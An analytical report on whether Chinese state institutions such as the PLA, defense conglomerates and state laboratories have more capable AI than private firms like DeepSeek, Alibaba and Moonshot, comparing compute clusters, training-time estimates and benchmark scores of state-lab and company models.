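# Does the Chinese State Have More Capable AI Than China's Private Companies?

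## Who builds AI for the Chinese state, and what "ahead" would mean

China's best-known AI comes from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which release chatbots and coding models that people around the world use and outsiders can test. The Chinese state also builds AI in military academies, arms manufacturers and government laboratories, but these institutions publish far less about their work, so one might suspect that the state has something better than the companies do. Whether it does depends a good deal on which institutions count as "the state" and what counts as being ahead.

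### The institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The military budget pays for the PLA's research bodies. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha trains officers and engineers and built the Tianhe supercomputers. The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing writes doctrine and runs laboratories. The Cyberspace Force, created in 2024 when the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, carries out operations on computer networks.

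The central government also owns the defense conglomerates, which depend largely on military orders but sell to civilians too. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) makes radars and electronics, China Aerospace Science and Technology (CASC) makes rockets and satellites, and NORINCO makes weapons for ground forces. Seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, supply these groups with research and graduates. The universities are run by a civilian ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The arms industry is still the core of military AI supply. Of the fifteen organizations that won the most AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown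 University.

State laboratories are formally civilian. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen depends mainly on government money. The Zhejiang provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, a private company, so the line between state and private labs is not always clear. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national academy under the central government, has a large network of institutes, some of which train their own AI models. CSET also counts the academy's affiliates among the leading military suppliers, so the military can use work from institutes that civilians run.

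The private companies are firms that do not report state ownership, though the state may still hold an indirect stake or have influence. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie. Fortune (2026) describes DeepSeek as a Hangzhou lab attached to a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, while MiniMax and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, have both sold shares in Hong Kong. None of these companies earns much from AI by American standards. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported annualized revenue of about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek and $4 billion for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Six leading Chinese developers together took in roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. A central government could easily match Moonshot's revenue, so lack of money alone would not rule out a state rival.

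Several important organizations fit none of these groups well. Huawei describes itself as a private, employee-owned company, but much of China's effort to replace American hardware, including in state laboratories, depends on the Ascend chips it designs. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company listed in Shenzhen, grew out of a university run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the state operator China Mobile is among its largest shareholders. The state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but they are phone and cloud businesses that train general-purpose models mostly to sell services. If a China Telecom model beat DeepSeek's, the state would own the better model, but that is hardly what worries people who ask about the PLA.

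Even Zhipu is a borderline case. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) says that researchers from Tsinghua, a public university, founded the company in 2019. The research organization Epoch AI credits some of Zhipu's models jointly to the company and the university.

### Three things "ahead" could mean

The simplest claim is that the state has a stronger general-purpose model, meaning one large system, trained in a state institution, that beats the companies' best across tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. This would be a "model lead". People usually mean this when they talk about a secret program. It is also the easiest claim to test, because a general-purpose model needs a great deal of computing power and a published one can be compared with others.

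A systems lead would mean that the state has better AI for particular military tasks, such as picking out ships in radar images, sorting intercepted signals or steering a group of drones. These systems can be small, but they need data, often data that no company can get. How well they work has little to do with scores on mathematics tests. If no company builds a sonar classifier, the navy's is the best in the country by default, and an outsider learns very little from that. The comparison is informative only if it is with a foreign military's equivalent, or with what a company could build with the same data.

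The remaining possibility is an access lead, meaning that the state can use everything the companies have and add something of its own. It might add classified data, extra computing power, or engineers who adapt a commercial model to military work. This is the hardest claim to refute, partly because any government can use what its companies sell or give away. It is unclear what else the state can access, such as unreleased models or user data, and whether its additions are worth much. A state that fed its own intelligence reports into a DeepSeek model would have a tool DeepSeek lacks, but the model itself would be no more capable.

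The same evidence can therefore support one kind of lead and count against another. Suppose a PLA unit publishes a procurement notice (a public request for bids) to install a DeepSeek model on an isolated network. That counts against a model lead, since a military with something better would have less reason to seek out DeepSeek, though a secret program might not share its model with ordinary units. The notice directly supports the access half of an access lead, but has no bearing on whether the PLA has better radar software. Low scores for a state laboratory's published model, or proof that the state owns few advanced chips, could likewise discredit the idea that the state has a superior general-purpose model, but would have no bearing on the quality of the PLA's specialized systems. Conversely, an impressive drone display does not show that the military has a great language model.

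### Open weights and training compute

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, distinguishes open models, whose developers publish the weights, from closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on private machines, and train it further on private data without the developer's permission or knowledge.

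Open weights give the Chinese state easy access to capable models, but not the exclusive access that an access lead would require. A PLA institute can run a Kimi or DeepSeek model on a network with no connection to the internet, but so can the Pentagon or a student in Brazil. Open weights therefore set a minimum for what the state has, without giving it an advantage over the companies that released them. Some Chinese models are not open. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters (another name for the weights), as available only through Alibaba's service, so a state body that wanted the weights would need Alibaba's cooperation.

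Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, or word fragment, times the number of tokens in its training text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion weights per token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate.

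More compute tends to produce a better model, but the relation is looser than people often assume, as Epoch's figures for some well-known systems show. The last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one score.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
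| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored far above the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute as Kimi and scored two points higher. Better methods and data account for much of Kimi's efficiency. American companies allege that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, does too.

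The compute figures also help estimate what a state program would need. A one-EFLOPS machine performs a billion billion operations per second (1,000 PFLOPS, the smaller unit Chinese laboratories often use). At full speed, it would complete DeepSeek-R1's 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in about 46 days. Several months is more realistic, because real training runs reach well under full speed and the figure leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that precede the final run. Even at full speed, the same machine would need almost sixteen years for Grok 4. A state laboratory with one good supercomputer and people who knew how to use it for training could therefore plausibly produce a model in DeepSeek-R1's class, but matching the largest American runs would be a far larger undertaking.

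### How far Chinese companies trail American ones

To judge whether the state is ahead of China's companies, we need to know where the companies stand. On Epoch's index, with data through December 2025, every model at the world frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to Congress from a think tank that favors tougher policy toward China, Mahmood (2026) found the same pattern on the same index through early April 2026.

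Epoch AI has a newer, smaller figure, but for a different comparison. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. When the best open model is Chinese, China as a whole is at most as far behind as that model, so its average lag in 2026 may well be closer to four months than seven. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same number for Chinese models specifically, citing a Mozilla report.

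Government testers at CAISI found a wider gap. In April 2026 they put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, though they rated it the most capable Chinese model they had tested so far. Two of their nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen in advance, which matters because a model trained on public test questions, or close imitations of them, can look more capable than it is. The eight-month estimate from these partly hidden tests and the four-month estimate from a broad index may both be fair measures of the same models.

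In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its claim on results from the evaluator Arena, where Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page. That result is real, but the skill is fairly narrow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3, Moonshot's best model, was still clearly behind on hacking, a skill that a military would care about. In tests by the British and American institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models.

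To judge whether someone could be secretly ahead, it is more useful to measure the gap between top American and Chinese models in months than in test scores, because a small gap in scores can be a long one in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap in scores "has closed almost completely", and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score on Epoch's index was under 6 percent below the best American one, that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it was also slightly below the score of o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in April. The percentage also means little because the index has no natural zero. Epoch fixes the scale by setting one older model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

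Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is less certain than its size. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and an American crackdown on distillation. Nearly all of these estimates fall between four and nine months, and seven is still a reasonable single figure. The estimates all compare released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones in house.

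A state program would have to beat the best Chinese company's model to be ahead, and the leading company keeps changing. CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025; by April it was DeepSeek V4, and by July Moonshot had Kimi K3. A secret laboratory that matched one of these firms could fall behind another within a few months. The gap between Chinese and American models also limits how large a hidden lead could be before it became extraordinary. A state model three months better than Kimi K3 would still trail the American frontier on most of these estimates. One a year better would be ahead of everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released, and its developers would have had to build it without the chips those companies can buy.

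## How much computing power state institutions control

A state laboratory in Shenzhen has a machine that could, on paper, have trained DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model of late 2024, in about eleven days. So a state program would not fail simply because it lacked a computer. But the best-known AI machines of state laboratories and cities add up to less than a tenth of China's AI computing power, and outside users take up the capacity of several of them. The largest American training runs would take years on the Shenzhen machine.

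### Laboratories and supercomputing centers

That machine is the successor to Peng Cheng Lab's Cloud Brain II, which the lab and Huawei developed together in 2020 for basic research in AI. They hoped Cloud Brain II would reach 1,000 PFLOPS, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020), which called it the largest AI computing platform in the world. It runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, AI accelerators that, like Nvidia's, carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the first Ascend at 256 trillion operations per second, so Cloud Brain II would need roughly 3,900 of them to reach that speed.

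Cloud Brain III should reach 16,000 PFLOPS when complete, according to 第一财经's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). In mid-October 2026, 10,000 PFLOPS went into trial operation while construction continued, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). The chips are Chinese, but neither report identifies the type. The machine is for training Chinese large models and for scientific AI, and is due to become a core node of the China Computing Network, a project to link computing centers across the country. In June it also came first in a world ranking of storage speed. Fast storage helps with training, since a run has to read enormous datasets and save its progress often, but the ranking doesn't measure how fast the machine computes.

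The cluster with the most AI chips is in Zhengzhou. Sugon, a computer maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built the Sugon 8000 as the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, which gives users time on remote machines. The site had 60,000 chips in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). In July, Sugon declared a system of 100,000 accelerator cards complete. According to a promotional article, 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), the system uses processors from Hygon and other Chinese designers, and Sugon has started work on a second system of the same size with a Beijing institute for scientific AI.

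Almost anyone can use the Sugon 8000. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) lists research institutions, universities, companies and individuals as its users. *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* (赵, 2026) reported that the machine was full within a week of entering service on July 9 and was handling an average of more than 150,000 jobs a day. A machine running that many jobs is not devoted to one giant model, but it probably could be, since more than 20 applications already run across the full system.

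Outsiders know most about LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, because its operators entered it in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It ranked first in both June and November 2026 (TOP500, 2026). It has no AI accelerators. Each of its roughly 22,000 nodes has two Chinese general-purpose LX2 processors with built-in circuits for matrix multiplication. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts its peak at 11 EFLOPS for the low-precision numbers common in AI. The report describes mostly scientific uses, such as climate forecasts, drug screening and turbulence simulations, although the machine can also train AI models.

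LineShine now leads the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Its entry gives 2025 as the installation year, so it was installed at least several months before it appeared on the list. Its rank may still be weak evidence about AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would miss the top five if the big American cloud companies entered their systems (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

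### City computing centers

Several cities have clusters in the same range as Cloud Brain III, and they mostly serve companies. Shenzhen's, which started up in March 2026, has about 14,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and a rated speed of 14,000 PFLOPS, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. That rating looks generous, because Blablová and Rahman put the chip at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 14,000 chips at that speed would total about 10,500 PFLOPS. Nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes signed up for the second phase, and the cluster's overall utilization rate is 92%.

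Beijing's AI Public Computing Platform passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025 and supports companies that train very large general-purpose models, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). In Zhuhai, it is hard to separate public from private computing power. Outside investors put more than a billion yuan into a cluster of over 3,000 PFLOPS that a city-owned group operates, according to 杨's *珠海“云上智城”建设加速* (2026).

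| Machine | Owner or operator | Chips | Rated speed (PFLOPS) | Status | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Peng Cheng Lab | Huawei Ascend | 1,000 | Installed 2020 | AI researchers |
| Cloud Brain III | Peng Cheng Lab | Chinese, type unknown | 10,000 of a planned 16,000 | Trial operation since October 2026 | Model developers, scientists |
| Sugon 8000 | Built by Sugon for the National Supercomputing Internet | Hygon and others | Unknown; 100,000 cards | In service since July 2026 | Institutes, companies, individuals |
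| LineShine | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen | LX2 | 11,000 | Installed 2025 | Mostly scientists |
| Shenzhen city cluster | Municipal project | Huawei Ascend 910C | 14,000 | Running since March 2026 | Companies, universities, institutes |
| Beijing AI Public Computing Platform | Public platform | Unknown | Over 10,000 | At this size since March 2025 | Mostly companies |
| Zhuhai cluster | City-owned operator, outside investors | Unknown | Over 3,000 | Running since August 2026 | Robotics and other AI companies |

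### What the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS counts

The speeds in the table are less comparable than they look, because a computer's speed depends on how many bits each number has. Physicists often want 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and the same hardware can process far more of these each second. LineShine's peak, in Dongarra's figures, is 2.7 EFLOPS at 64 bits and 11 at 16 bits, and LineShine can do about 40 billion billion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Huawei's newest unit of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips offers one EFLOPS at 8 bits and two at 4 bits, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026). If Cloud Brain III's 16,000 PFLOPS is an 8-bit figure, its 16-bit speed is probably about half that.

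The largest number in the debate comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which reported in the first half of 2026 that China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing power. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from the government research institute 中国信息通信研究院, divides computing capacity into general-purpose computing, AI computing and supercomputing. The ministry's total covers AI computing for the whole country, so it includes both Alibaba's data centers and Peng Cheng Lab's.

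The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared the total with China's machines on the Top500 and raised the possibility of a vast "dark pool" of unreported computing. But the Top500 only covers machines whose owners choose to enter them. It ranks each machine by how fast it solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. China stopped entering new machines in 2023, and cloud companies rarely enter theirs. The same article acknowledges that the ministry's figure shrinks to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS when converted to the Top500's precision. The 6,000-fold gap fell to about 750-fold when a single new machine, LineShine, joined the list in June, so the ratio mostly reflects which owners chose to enter.

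A separate estimate gives a total close to the ministry's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, and that this was roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Chinese customers together had just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, that is around 1,000 EFLOPS. Epoch counts only leading chips, leaves out smuggled ones, and uses data some months older than the ministry's, so a gap of less than a factor of two is unsurprising and does not imply a hidden supercomputer.

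The state's six machines with a rated speed in the table total about 49 EFLOPS. The Sugon 8000's speed is a guess, but if each of its cards were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, it would add 38 EFLOPS and bring the sum to about 87. That is under 5 percent of the ministry's total and about 9 percent of the total derived from Epoch's figure. The sum is a minimum because it leaves out smaller city centers and any machines the military has not announced. The city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia alone has more than 125 EFLOPS, nearly all of it AI capacity, according to 廉 (2026), but that figure is not broken down by owner.

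### Company fleets and the private share

Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity worldwide rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7.

The finding is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public data on about 500 systems. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The data probably include a larger share of government systems than of company systems, because governments tend to publish more, so the true private share may be higher. It is less clear whether this holds in China, where some public institutions are secretive.

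No one seems to have published a version of the 40-to-80 figure for China alone, and one would be hard to interpret. Pilz and colleagues call a system private if a company owns it, public if a government body or university does, and mixed if both do or if a private project got more than a quarter of its money from a government. Under a literal reading of this rule, a data center owned by the state-owned China Telecom is private. The Zhuhai cluster could be public or private, depending on who owns the machines. A Chinese split would have to separate bodies the state runs directly, companies it owns, and private firms such as Alibaba. The state-owned companies' share could be large enough to change the answer.

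Epoch AI also doesn't break its Chinese total down by company, so the number of chips that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own has to be judged from purchases. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, and those three companies were among the important customers. Most of the chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls. Even so, the number imported in that one year was about 70 times the 14,000 chips in Shenzhen's city cluster.

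Tencent made capital investments of 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*. That was less than planned, because for long stretches the company could not get the chips it wanted. It spent another 31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Zhuhai cluster cost between one and two billion yuan for its 3,000 PFLOPS, and at that price a finished Cloud Brain III would cost roughly 5 to 11 billion. Tencent's first-quarter spending was roughly three to six times that amount, though some of it presumably went on buildings and other equipment.

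Companies are also planning computing sites much larger than any announced state laboratory. In August, the green-technology company Envision opened an AI campus in Inner Mongolia designed to grow beyond two gigawatts (Envision, 2026). LineShine, by comparison, draws about 42 megawatts. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch's 5 percent figure leaves out, though this is presumably less useful to a military laboratory that has to protect secrets.

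The Chinese companies still don't have much computing power by American standards. xAI's Colossus had about 200 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision in March 2025, according to the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. That is more than twice the rough total for all seven state machines in the table.

### How long a state machine would need

The rule of thumb for training compute includes a factor of six because training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more.

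The time a run takes is its compute divided by the machine's actual speed, which is the rated speed times utilization. Utilization is the fraction of the rated arithmetic that does useful work. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Cloud Brain II would need about 109 days to train DeepSeek-V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud Brain II can theoretically do 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁷ at 35 percent utilization, so the same training would take it 9.4 million seconds. A finished Cloud Brain III, sixteen times as fast, would need about a week.

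The same calculation works for newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, whose active parameter count and training token count are both public, would take about 1.5 times as long to train as DeepSeek-V3. For the other models in the table below, we use Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cloud Brain II | Cloud Brain III now | Cloud Brain III finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
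| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 109 days | 11 days | 7 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 139 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 159 days | 16 days | 10 days |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 496 days | 50 days | 31 days |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 45 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |

By this calculation, Peng Cheng Lab could repeat the final training run of any Chinese model in the table within two months on its current hardware. The 35 percent figure is an assumption. Pilz and colleagues use 40 percent for large runs in general, which would cut Cloud Brain II's time for DeepSeek-V3 to 95 days. At 20 percent, it would take 190 days.

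These times also leave out experiments and failed runs. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting experiments. A laboratory whose computer was just big enough for the final run would have little spare capacity for experiments to work out what to run. It could avoid much of that work by copying published designs, such as DeepSeek's, but it would then be following the companies rather than overtaking them.

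Hardware faults also cause delays. The first phase of Shenzhen's city cluster had an average daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand, according to DIGITIMES Asia. If that means 3 chips in every 10,000 fail each day, a cluster of 14,000 would lose about four chips daily. One failed chip can halt a run on thousands of chips until engineers or software replace it and restart the run from the last saved copy. Frequent saving limits how much work is lost, which is one reason Cloud Brain III's fast storage is useful.

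Software may be the harder problem for a state laboratory that has to use Chinese chips. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman described Huawei's programming tools as poorly documented and prone to bugs and crashes. Their data include 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent of which were trained on Western hardware. Many teams kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's Ascend chips to run finished models. Things have improved since, and DIGITIMES Asia reports that the Shenzhen cluster kept 93 percent of the ideal speed-up as it spread the training of a very large Huawei model over more chips. That figure comes from the project's own promoters, and it measures only how well the work divides among chips, so each chip could still be working far below its rated speed.

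Finally, these machines are shared. The government could presumably clear other users off Cloud Brain III for two weeks if it badly wanted to train a model, and few outsiders would notice. Reserving the machine for a year of experiments would be more disruptive, because the scientists and model developers it was built for would have to go elsewhere, and the Zhengzhou and Shenzhen clusters have little spare capacity for them.

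## How state laboratories' models compare with those of private companies

In the spring of 2021, the largest language model in China was PanGu-α, which Peng Cheng Lab, a state laboratory, trained with Huawei on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. It had up to 200 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) knew of no larger Chinese model when they wrote *PanGu-α*. Five years later, the best published Chinese models all come from companies, and some of the strongest models from state laboratories were built on weights that Alibaba released for free.

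Also in 2021, the year of PanGu-α, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, released WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of text and images. The academy described it as the biggest model in the world and had 22 partner companies for it, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). So for a while state-backed institutions had something like a lead over Chinese companies in models, although Huawei, which describes itself as a private company, helped build PanGu-α.

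These models were less capable than their size suggested, though. When Zeng and colleagues stopped training PanGu-α, its prediction errors were still falling, and they called the model under-trained. Partway through training, they had also moved half of the chips to other experiments. By 2023 the Beijing academy was releasing Aquila2, a 34-billion-parameter model that was respectable for its size but no longer unusual. *UHGEval* (2023), a test of how often Chinese models make things up, compared it with models from companies such as Alibaba and Baichuan, the largest of which had 53 billion parameters.

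### PengCheng.Mind and the cost of too many parameters

Peng Cheng Lab kept building very large models for longer. Its next one, PengCheng.Mind, dates from about 2023 and has 201 billion parameters. The lab developed it from PanGu-α and trained it on 1.5 trillion tokens, again with Ascend 910 chips. The published settings split the work across 48 copies of the model, each spread over 72 chips, for a total of 3,456 chips. That is most of the number Cloud Brain II would need to reach its rated speed.

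By the usual formula, this training run took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 201 billion parameters × 1.5 trillion tokens). At 35 percent utilization, that would have taken the 3,456 chips about ten weeks. It is 55 percent of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 a year or so later. With less than twice the compute, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many.

Peng Cheng Lab needed 5.4 times as much arithmetic per token for PengCheng.Mind as DeepSeek needed for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek's model has more than three times as many parameters. PengCheng.Mind is a dense model, so it uses all 201 billion of its parameters to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in many small networks, called experts, and it uses only a few of these for each token, so each token is processed with only 37 billion parameters.

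A model with too little training text is weaker for a reason that researchers can put in a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the prediction error of a dense model roughly follows

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it reads more. Both have diminishing returns, so once a model is very large, another billion parameters barely reduces its error, while more text still would. Hoffmann and colleagues' results are often boiled down to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter for a given compute budget. PengCheng.Mind had 7.5. By that rule, Peng Cheng Lab should have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters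 on 2.5 trillion tokens for the same money.

Estimates of how much compute PengCheng.Mind's split wasted range from under 10 percent to about 40 percent, depending on which published fit of the curve is used. The loss is significant but not disastrous, and the model's dense design probably did more harm. The formula also leaves out the benefits of cleaning the data and of the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Companies had put a great deal of work into both.

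By 2023, companies were training smaller models on more text. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) gives training sets of 2.6 trillion tokens for Baichuan's models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and up to 3 trillion for Alibaba's early Qwen models. The larger Baichuan model would have needed about a ninth of PengCheng.Mind's compute, though it was trained on 70 percent more text. It was also far cheaper to use than PengCheng.Mind, which needs 16 Ascend chips to answer a question, and that difference matters a lot to a company with customers.

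Peng Cheng Lab's more recent language work is much smaller in scale. In December 2025 its researchers and a larger group from Tsinghua University published Kaiyuan-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, along with all of its training data. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beats others of its size whose developers also publish their data, and comes close to Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from the previous year. Luo and colleagues present themselves as academics without enough computing power to train on the tens of trillions of tokens that companies use. That is a little surprising given the lab's machines, but a big computer shared by many users leaves little time for any one team.

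### Intern-S1 and Alibaba's Qwen

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest published models among the state laboratories considered here. It began with its own general-purpose line, InternLM, which *TPTU* (2023) lists at 120 billion parameters. Its recent flagship models have a different origin. *Intern-S1* (2025) states that the model's language component is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Shanghai researchers added components for images and for measurements over time, such as seismic waves, then trained the combined model on another 5 trillion tokens of text, over half of them scientific.

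The researchers used the same method to build Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model released on February 4, 2026. They gave Intern-S1 four times as many experts by adding copies of experts that were already well trained. They then trained the expanded model on another 6 trillion tokens, and the copies diverged as training went on. The model uses eight of its 512 experts for each token, or about 22 billion parameters, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

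Measured by computation, Alibaba did about three-quarters of the training behind a state laboratory's trillion-parameter model, excluding reinforcement learning, the final stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The two rounds of further training in Shanghai took roughly 0.7 × 10²⁴ and 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 22 billion active parameters throughout.

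The lab tested Intern-S1-Pro against company models of about the same date. These are some of the scores in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), where higher is better:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Intern-S1-Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Reasoning across sciences | 55.5 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
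| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 49.7 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| SFE | Scientific images | 52.7 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 |
| XLRS-Bench | Very large satellite and aerial images | 52.8 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 74.3 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| GAIA (text only) | Multi-step tasks with web search | 77.4 | 47.8 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
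| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 80.9 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 85.4 |

Intern-S1-Pro beat Kimi K2.5 on eight of the nine science benchmarks. The two were close to even on the twelve general benchmarks, but Kimi won every one that tested knowledge, mathematics or programming. It led by almost 11 points in programming, which is probably the skill that matters most commercially and a good part of what hacking requires. The Shanghai lab did improve on its base model, since Intern-S1-Pro is well ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B, a close relative of that base, at multi-step tasks.

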